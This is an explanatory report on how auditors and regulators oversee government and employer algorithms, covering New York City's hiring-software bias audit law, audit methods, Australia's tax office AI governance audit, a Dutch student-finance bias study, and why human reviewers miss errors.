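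The service and the inspectorate also disagree about whether OxRec is AI. The service argued that it is not, because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that the EU's AI Act does not require this, and that OxRec qualifies because it derived its weights from data. They consider it a high-risk system, which would have to meet most of the act's requirements from August 2030. They do not count the three sexual offence questionnaires as AI, because people devised the rules for adding up the points. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec to examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins, a boundary that will decide which legal duties apply.

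## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

The public overseers discussed so far examined software that governments used or approved. New York City requires employers to have independent auditors test their hiring software for bias, and a city department enforces the requirement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported that this enforcement was ineffective.

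### Which software needs an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

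The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program to score CVs. One interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The other's recruiters see the score but give more weight to work experience, so it does not need one.

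The employer is responsible for the audit, although the software company can commission one for its customers to share. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company. The city does not approve or license auditors.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit results on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

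### The impact ratio

The auditor works out a selection rate, the share of applicants that the tool puts forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of employers' published audits, that US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. This rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the city's own example audits, for a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144,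 although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in seven by chance. The city has set no standard for statistical significance and lets the auditor decide whether there are enough data.

Like the flagging rate in Britain's assessment of its benefits model, the impact ratio does not show whether a tool picks the right people. To check this, an auditor would need to know how well people did in the job, which nobody knows for the applicants the tool rejected.

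Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a firm that has carried out many of the audits.

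### How the state's auditors tested enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The Comptroller's auditors examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. To see what happened to complaints, they made test calls to 311, the city's hotline. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary of the audit by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

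The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received very few complaints about hiring software in those two years, and a better hotline might not raise that number much. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that gave no notice. But in its guidance, the city asks them to include the name and type of the tool, and applicants who received no notice may not know that software assessed them.

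The Comptroller's auditors also repeated a review by the department, which had found one problem among 32 companies that, according to researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, had published bias audits. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

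Both reviews covered the same companies, so the gap is strong evidence that the department's checks were too superficial. It does not show that all 17 were real violations. It also can't show how many employers ignored the law altogether, because every company in the sample had published something.

The department had a workbook for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but the auditors found that it had made little use of either. It did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year. The auditors also looked for potential violators in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which the department had not done.

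### The department's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Six months earlier, its commissioner had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

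The lack of resources reasonably explains why the department did few investigations. But with so few, it had little basis for judging how common violations were, especially after the auditors found many more than the department did in the same companies.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up ways to find violations that no one has complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look into some. Without these steps, the department will still not know how widespread non-compliance is.

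### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

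These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Others may have sent notices by email, or paid for an audit and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not be typical of the city.

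Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply. The employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and the law does not require it to explain its decision to anyone.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. If the auditors are right, the department could ask employers without a published audit what software they use and how they use it. It could then tell many of the lawful cases from the unlawful ones.

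Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine for using one tool unlawfully for a year is $547,500, at $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law but chose not to post the audit. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but could not establish why.

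### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and job. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

The earlier Cornell study had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Part of the difference between the two results arises because the Cornell figure counts ratios and the other counts audits, which can each contain many ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each independently has a 3% chance of being below 0.8, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will be.

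Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 white applicants and 72 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 36% ÷ 40% = 0.9. Another 50 applicants have not stated their race. If all 50 are Black and the tool rejected every one of them, the true figures are:

Selection rate: 72 ÷ 250 = 28.8%

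Impact ratio: 28.8% ÷ 40% = 0.72

Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits that gave the number of people with missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledged that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

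Auditors can use test data when an employer does not have enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so the ratios tend to look good regardless of how the real tool behaves.

An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. An employer that supplied data on 500 of 100,000 applicants could have rejected every woman among its 500 and barely changed the published ratio. The audit may still be a useful test of the tool, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about that employer's hiring.

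### Who pays, who sets the scope and who checks

Unlike a public audit office, a bias auditor depends on its client for the fee, the data and next year's contract. The city's independence rules prohibit other financial ties between the two but allow the client to pay the auditor. Private assessors of AI developers can face the same conflict of interest.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law for *Auditing Work*. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their own tools exempt. Employers can therefore influence the law's scope both when the city writes the rules and when they decide whether those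 rules apply to their software.

The rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, because clients may have chosen not to publish audits that their tools failed.

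The department is supposed to check the results, but employers do not have to send it their audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would make missing renewals easy to spot and prevent employers from quietly replacing old results. Employers would also have to register the tools they consider exempt and explain why, to address null compliance.

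### Disclosures that would not otherwise exist

Despite its faults, the law has made public some figures that employers would normally keep private. Wright and colleagues note that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law would typically need to pursue a complaint to obtain them. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of all 116 audits into an open dataset. Researchers could criticise the missing data and invented scores because employers had to publish some details of the audits, and the Comptroller's auditors could find faults that the department had missed.

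The published audits are a selection, so they can show that some hiring tools have low impact ratios but not how common such tools are. Some companies also overstate what an audit means. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but a table of impact ratios cannot establish that.

The law has also changed employers' behaviour without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools. Whether this helped applicants depends on who screens them now, and employers do not have to publish selection rates for human recruiters.

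A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants about hiring software but, unlike New York City's law, will not require a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A court or the state's human rights commission may consider any bias tests the employer has done when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to run tests, but applicants may never see the results unless someone brings a case.

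New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. City & State (2026) reports that state auditors found that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI systems they use, and that some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. By April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the AI recommendations that the Comptroller had made three years earlier.

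## What each audit method can and cannot detect

New York's bias audits do not show whether hiring software picks suitable people, and other audit methods have blind spots too.

| Method | What auditors need | Where overseers or journalists used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey or inventory | Answers from every agency | Dutch and Swedish government agencies | Systems that agencies forget or do not recognise |
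| Document review against criteria | Files, interviews and a list of criteria | Nine Dutch algorithms, Ontario's AI purchases, US veterans' hospitals, Australia's tax office | Wrong results from a well-documented system |
| Test of IT controls | Access lists and records of changes | Dutch pension, housing benefit and customs systems | Mistakes in the version that officials approved |
| Re-reading the owner's own tests | The test files, not just a summary | Ontario's note-takers and facial recognition, Canada's telephone agents | Anything the owner did not test |
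| Linking outputs to outcomes | Records of what happened in each case | Chicago's gunshot detectors, Swedish benefit for parents of sick children (journalists) | Cases that the system never flagged |
| Asking the system questions | Questions with known answers | Canada's tax chatbot | Rare errors, if the questions are few |
| Rerunning or rebuilding the model | The code or model, and a formula or data | Dutch reoffending score, Rotterdam's welfare model (journalists) | Whether a correct formula suits the people it scores |

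Outsiders often cannot get the information that the more demanding methods require. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on the data that statistical audits need, notes that public bodies rarely share information about their algorithms despite freedom of information laws. The Dutch government, for example, refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. Audit offices are better placed to use these methods because they have a legal right of access.

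### Surveys and inventories

A survey can cover a whole government at little cost, and auditors can use the results to choose systems for closer examination. But agencies supply the answers and may get them wrong. The US Department of Homeland Security listed 21 uses of AI in its 2022 inventory, two of them in cybersecurity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US national audit office, examined those two and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one was not AI and that the department did not verify such entries.

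The auditors could find that mistake because the system was on the list, but a system that an agency has left off is much harder to find.

Even a complete list of AI systems may reveal little about how officials use them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, points out that algorithms often shift discretion among frontline staff, software and managers without removing it. An entry for a fraud model might include the fact that a caseworker makes the final decision, but not how often caseworkers overrule the model.

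### What the guidance tells auditors to ask for

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject. The joint paper includes a catalogue of audit questions based on the offices' experience with software projects and trial audits of machine learning.

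The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* explains the main risks behind the questions. Developers often try to improve one measure of performance and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may not tell the developers what they need from it. An agency that buys a model may not know how to maintain it.

Some of the questions require no technical knowledge. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, a data scientist at Norway's audit office, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants leave. Norway's audit office helped write the white paper.

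Developers should train a model on one set of past cases and test it on another. If they use the same cases for both, the model can do well by memorising the answers and then perform much worse on new cases. An auditor can ask for the case numbers in each set and look for cases that appear in both. Auditors can also ask how the model compares with simpler ones. If ten written rules find 95 frauds and a complex model finds 100 in the same claims, the agency may have little reason to use a model it cannot explain.

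Norway's audit office combined the white paper with the Dutch audit framework to assess four AI systems, one of them for medical diagnosis. In Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, auditors rate each requirement as low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and work out a percentage for each ethical principle. If a system rates high on two privacy requirements, medium on one and low on another, its score for privacy is:

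(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 62.5%

A percentage like this can hide a serious gap, whereas in the Dutch audit one high risk was enough to fail an algorithm. The Norwegian auditors do not treat the score as a pass or fail, because a low rating may be good enough for some systems.

Auditors also ask whether the model discriminates, which they can rarely determine from documents alone. The framework describes two tests. Auditors can count how many people in each group the model wrongly selects, or they can change one characteristic and see whether the result changes, as journalists did with Rotterdam's model. According to the framework, leaving out characteristics such as ethnicity does not by itself make a model fair.

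The American guidance, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring, along with questions and audit procedures for them. To check the reliability of training data, for example, auditors collect samples and the agency's assessment, do their own statistical analysis, and interview people ranging from IT staff to civil liberties advocates.

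An auditor using both guides to examine a model that flags housing benefit claims might ask the agency for:

- the model's written purpose and the name of the official responsible for it
- the supplier's contract, including its terms on updates and technical documents
- the sources of the training data, a sample of the data, and an explanation of how developers separated training cases from test cases
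- the code and the test results for different groups of claimants
- the monitoring results since launch, and how far performance may fall before the agency retrains the model

An official told Federal News Network that GAO first applied its framework in the Homeland Security audit. The auditors chose 11 practices, and HSToday reports that the department had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. It had not carried out the other two, which were documenting where the data came from and assessing whether they were reliable. This is a serious gap in a security system, but it does not show that the system missed any attacks. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

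The European audit offices have since worked with Brazil's on a newer catalogue, which comes with a tool for collecting evidence. According to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, it covers a system's whole life, from governance to monitoring in use, and will help public bodies to "avoid surprises at audit". Agencies that know the questions in advance will probably keep better records. But some may produce the documents without changing how they run their systems, and an auditor who only reads documents might not notice.

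### A governance audit of Australia's tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published its first audit of an agency's AI governance in February 2025. The audit examined whether the Australian Taxation Office had effective arrangements for adopting AI. The auditors read records and emails, met officials, had staff walk them through systems and analysed selected models. They looked most closely at 14 models the tax office introduced between July 2023 and May 2024, and at a group of models used to check deductions for work-related expenses. The audit cost about A$893,000.

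The auditors had trouble finding out what AI the tax office used. The office gave them a list of 43 models it had built, along with some chatbots and other tools, and told them in September 2024 that there was nothing else. A month later, it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. It had retired the original models for that work, but later told the auditors that it was using commercial software with AI to extract intelligence from large amounts of data.

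The ANAO's most prominent figure is that 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment, in which staff consider matters such as privacy, legality and unfair bias. But the tax office had required these assessments only since January 2022, for new or significantly changed work. Of the 22 models introduced after that date, 12 had no assessment. The tax office considered that only two older models had changed significantly, and neither had one. By its own reading of the rules, the share of models without a required assessment was therefore:

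(12 + 2) ÷ (22 + 2) = 58%

The ANAO considered this reading inconsistent with the tax office's guidance, which also counts updates to a model or its data as significant changes.

For the 14 recent models, the auditors looked for evidence that staff had taken particular steps:

| Step | Models with evidence of it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Approval by the part of the office that would use the model | 14 |
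| Data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Technical measures of performance after launch | 1 |
| Assessment of bias during development | 0 |
| Acceptance tests with users | 0 |
| Monitoring of effects such as revenue or staff time saved | 0 |

The models had all been in use for less than a year, which partly excuses the lack of monitoring. The tax office also argued that performance was difficult to measure for ten of them because they look for patterns in data without labelled examples. Neither point explains why the office had no evidence that it checked for bias during development.

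The auditors also found that official records could be misleading. Staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for the models were "reviewed and accepted", so an auditor who read only the checklists would have reported full compliance. But the auditors found evidence of approval for only 18 of the documents. The tax office replied that staff might have recorded final versions elsewhere.

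The ANAO concluded that the arrangements were partly effective and made seven recommendations. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO, 2025) agreed to all of them and aimed to introduce a common way of monitoring its models' performance by December 2026.

None of these findings shows whether the models pick the right taxpayers. The closest evidence in the audit is the tax office's own "strike rates" for two models that check work-related expenses. These rates, the share of completed reviews in which staff adjusted at least one claim, were 97.86% and 99.60%.

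The tax office's regular reports did not compare these figures with the rates before it introduced the models. If experienced staff had already found something to adjust in 97% of the cases they chose, the models would have added little. There was some evidence of improvement from the design stage. In a test that the tax office ran itself on data from 2015 to 2020, one model was 19 percentage points better than an earlier method at selecting cases with errors. Strike rates also do not cover the incorrect claims that the models missed.

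The tax office had noticed that men were over-represented in audits of these claims. It decided that the model was not the source of a bias, because men claim larger amounts. Comparing the strike rates of men and women would hardly test that explanation. If men and women each made up half of the cases behind the 97.86% figure, and one group had a strike rate of 100%, the other's would still be about 96%. An auditor would learn more by comparing how much money staff disallowed per case.

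### Checking whether the results are right

Auditors can start with little effort by reviewing tests that the system's owner has already run. Ontario's auditors learned from the province's evaluations that the AI note-takers had made things up, and Canada's auditors found that the tax agency had overrated its telephone agents. But auditors can't find a problem this way if the owner has never tested for it.

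Linking a system's outputs to outcomes gives more direct evidence of whether the system is useful, but only if someone has recorded the outcomes. Chicago's police records were too poor to determine how many gunshot alerts were false, and Dutch police did not record what their motorway system's hits led to. Auditors can partly make up for missing records by checking a random sample of decisions themselves.

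To detect rare mistakes, the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Auditors who check 300 decisions and find no mistakes can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they check only 30 and find no mistakes, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

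Auditors can question a public chatbot without seeing its code, as Canada's auditors did. They should ask a generative chatbot each question several times because its answers may vary, whereas a rule-based chatbot normally gives the same answer each time.

Auditors need the code to find out whether software follows its specification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, includes code audits among six methods for inspecting online platforms, and considers them useful for understanding what an algorithm's designers intended. A code audit revealed the swapped formulas in the Dutch reoffending score. A test of IT controls could easily have missed that mistake, because programmers had made it before launch, and strict limits on who could change the software would have helped to keep it in place.

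Auditors can rerun a model on old cases only if the agency has kept the necessary code, data and records. Australia's tax office stored past versions of its code, but for some of its expenses models it had not recorded why it chose certain weights or which version of outside software it used. The office told the ANAO that it had to balance keeping old data for reruns against deleting data it no longer needed. Auditors may therefore need to tell an agency years in advance what they will want to rerun.

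### Looking for bias without demographic data

Auditors often cannot compare groups because nobody has recorded who belongs to each one. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and Britain's benefits department had no usable data on race for its model. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a technique for this situation on a case where they already knew the answer.

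From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used a rule-based algorithm to help choose which students to investigate. DUO wanted to find students who received a grant for living away from their parents but lived at home. The algorithm gave each student up to 180 points, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents. It labelled anyone with at least 60 points "high risk".

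In 2023, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, where several of the researchers work, began using national statistics to study the algorithm. It found that the algorithm disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with a parent who was). The education minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

For the new study, the researchers gave their software the three characteristics and the risk classifications of 214,599 students from 2014, but no information about origin. The software then worked in steps:

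1. It put all the students in one group and split it in two, keeping students with similar characteristics together.
2. It looked for the group in which the classifications varied most. As each student was either high-risk or not, this was the group where the high-risk share was closest to half. It split that group too.
3. It repeated this until the groups reached a minimum size.

Software that searches for the most unequal group will find one even in random data. The researchers therefore kept 20% of the students out of the search and used them to test whether the differences were real. The software found three groups, or clusters:

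| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical students | At university, far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, near parents |
| Classified as high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

To estimate the last row, the researchers used totals from the national statistics office for each combination of education, age and distance. Suppose a cluster contained only two combinations, one with 600 students, half of them of non-European background, and the other with 400 students, a fifth of them of non-European background. The share for the cluster would be:

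(600 × 50% + 400 × 20%) ÷ 1,000 = 38%

The cluster with the most high-risk students also had by far the largest estimated share with a non-European background, which matches the earlier finding. But the gaps in the high-risk row are weak evidence by themselves, because the algorithm used only the three characteristics that also defined the clusters and so was almost certain to flag some clusters more than others. The evidence of unequal treatment by origin comes from the last row, for which the researchers still needed demographic data, but only totals.

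The technique also cannot show whether the extra suspicion was justified. DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand, so the researchers compared how often the algorithm flagged each cluster, not how often it was right. They acknowledge that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and offer it as a starting point for experts. The tool may also overlook small groups. If the minimum cluster size is 5,000, a badly treated group of 1,000 students can go unnoticed inside a larger cluster.

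The technique could be more useful for complex models. The Dutch algorithm had only 160 combinations of characteristics, few enough for the statistics office to provide a total for each. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs and far too many combinations for that. Auditors could use the software to group the combinations into a few clusters, then ask a statistics office for the ethnic make-up of each cluster, without seeing any individual's ethnicity. A participant at a GAO forum held for its framework suggested another approach, estimating people's ethnicity from their surnames and where they live.

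### Whether auditors have the technical skills

Beckstrom argues that auditors do not necessarily need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. Many of the audited agencies had neither. The National Audit Office expects more of auditors, including a good grasp of how machine learning works, understanding of common programming languages and basic knowledge of cloud services.

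In the foreword to the tax office audit, Australia's Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would keep auditing governance while it developed the ability to test AI tools more deeply, which would require investment in skills and methods. Meanwhile, the number of Australian government bodies that reported using AI had risen from 27 to 56 in a year. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues reported that other audit organisations in the Netherlands were eager to examine algorithms but had struggled to start.

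Recent joint work has also concentrated on governance. Twelve European audit offices, including those of France, Italy and Poland, finished a parallel audit in March 2026. It examined how prepared governments were to introduce AI, according to SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli audit office, which coordinated the work. Public authorities are already moving from pilots to full-scale use, according to the foreword to *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the report from EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. As full-scale use grows, auditors will have more real decisions to test.

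Audit offices are trying to build the skills to audit AI. EUROSAI has launched a free course on the subject, coordinated by Estonia's audit office, according to an announcement by TCU, Brazil's audit office (*International Course Explores Auditing Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*). From 2022 to 2025, an international programme helped audit offices use technology in their work and audit the technology that governments use. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026) invites audit offices to work together on AI and other technical tools for audits. *AI Auditing*, by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, proposes a method for auditing algorithms from design to use and warns that generative AI poses new challenges for auditors.

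## How the failing systems had passed approval

Officials had approved, or at least allowed, each of the systems in which auditors later found faults. The faults got past them in several ways, sometimes more than one in the same system. The published findings on Chicago's gunshot detectors and Canada's tax chatbot are about performance and don't show how those systems passed approval.

### No check, or only someone's word

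Some systems were never checked in a way that could have revealed their faults. The Dutch police and the passport photo office introduced their algorithms when the government had no basic requirements for them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had not classed its chatbots as high-impact, so staff could use them to write clinical notes without the testing that federal rules required for high-impact systems. New York employers could avoid a bias audit by deciding that the city's law did not cover their software. In Michigan, the unemployment agency used its system to accuse people of fraud without anyone reviewing the accusations.

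A requirement is also of little use if staff can skip it. Australia's tax office put 12 models into service without the ethics assessment its own rules required.

Other checks relied on self-attestation. Supply Ontario accepted security declarations from suppliers of AI scribes, and staff at the Australian tax office signed checklists stating that colleagues had accepted design documents, often without evidence that the colleagues had done so. Such statements can be honest and still wrong, since a supplier may believe its product is secure because it has never hired anyone to attack it.

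The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario compared the province's approach with England's. In April 2025, England's National Health Service told its hospitals and doctors to use only scribes that had passed a safety assessment and were registered with the medical devices regulator. Suppliers must also meet clinical requirements on accuracy. How much this improves on Ontario's approach depends on who verifies that suppliers meet those requirements, and the auditors did not describe this.

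### Tests that changed nothing

Ontario's evaluators found errors in the notes of all 20 approved scribes, but the scoring rule gave accuracy too little weight to exclude any of them. Britain's benefits department had some evidence before launch that some of its models selected too many older people, and it went ahead. Rotterdam's project team warned in 2018 that the welfare model might keep sending investigators back to the same people, and the city used it until 2021. The Swedish inspectorate reached its conclusion about unequal treatment after the fraud model was in use, but the agency was also free to keep using it.

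An approver can prevent this by deciding before the test which results will disqualify a system. But if Supply Ontario had rejected every scribe that made a mistake, it would have approved none of the 20, and doctors might have turned to tools that nobody had checked. A better rule would separate dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug, from trivial ones, and compare the software's notes with notes that doctors write.

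### The wrong people or the wrong version

A system can also do well in a test that differs too much from real use. Ontario's ministry relied on a facial recognition test with 214 people who were not representative of the province's population. The Dutch probation service adopted a reoffending score whose weights came from data on Swedish prisoners.

After the researchers tested that score, OxRec, programmers also introduced a fault by swapping two formulas in the probation officers' software. Rotterdam changed its welfare model's inputs after the 2017 trial, so the trial had not tested the version that journalists later examined.

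Sometimes the software stays the same after approval, but people use it differently. Ontario's government approved Microsoft Copilot Chat for its staff because a data protection feature keeps what they type within the government's secure environment. The feature turns on automatically in Microsoft Edge, where staff are already signed in. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that staff could bypass it by opening the chatbot in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account. The ministry agreed to address the risk and is considering whether to restrict access from other browsers.

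Testing could not have settled whether Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch benefits department's risk model were lawful, because a test can only show what a program does. A lawyer has to determine whether the agency is allowed to do it, preferably in writing before launch.

### How many tests it takes to see a fault

Even a test on the right people can miss a fault by luck. Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of a system's outputs. The chance that one randomly chosen output is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent outputs are all free of it is:

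(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the fault appears in 20% of outputs, two tests will both miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). A tester needs 14 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it is still 5.5% after 13 tests and falls to 4.4% after 14.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that two tests both miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
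| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2,995 |

For rare faults, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

Ontario's two recordings were therefore far too few to show that a scribe was safe, but some of the faults were so common that two were enough to reveal them. Eleven scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in one of their two notes, and six missed them in both. That makes 23 faulty notes out of 40, or 57.5%. If every scribe had this fault equally often, the chance of one getting through both tests without it would be:

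(1 − 0.575)² ≈ 18%

Out of 20 scribes, that would be three or four, and three got through. The test worked, but the decision made after it was wrong.

The formula assumes that testers choose cases at random from those the system will face in use. If a scribe makes mistakes only when the patient has a strong accent, testing it on 299 recordings of patients without one won't reveal the problem.

A fault that affects only one group is harder to find. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly rejects 20% of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The people wrongly rejected are 1% of the population, so a random sample of 214 people would include none of them about 12% of the time. On average it would include about two, too few for anyone to notice that they belonged to the same group.

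### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Ontario's procurement minister, the Dutch probation service and Britain's benefits department all defended their systems partly by saying that people check the output. How well this works depends on how often those people notice mistakes. If 10% of an AI scribe's notes contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of those errors, 2% of the final notes will still contain a serious error. If doctors catch only 20%, 8% of the final notes will.

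Experiments give little reason to expect that people reviewing an AI system's recommendations about other people will catch most of the bad ones. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported on one in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system was programmed to be either fair or discriminatory, and the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one. The fair version reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

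*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, cites a hiring study with a similar result. Without AI, people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but when a racially biased system made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

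These radiologists followed bad advice even though they had the image in front of them. According to the review, the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would leave doctors fewer mistakes to catch but might also make them less watchful.

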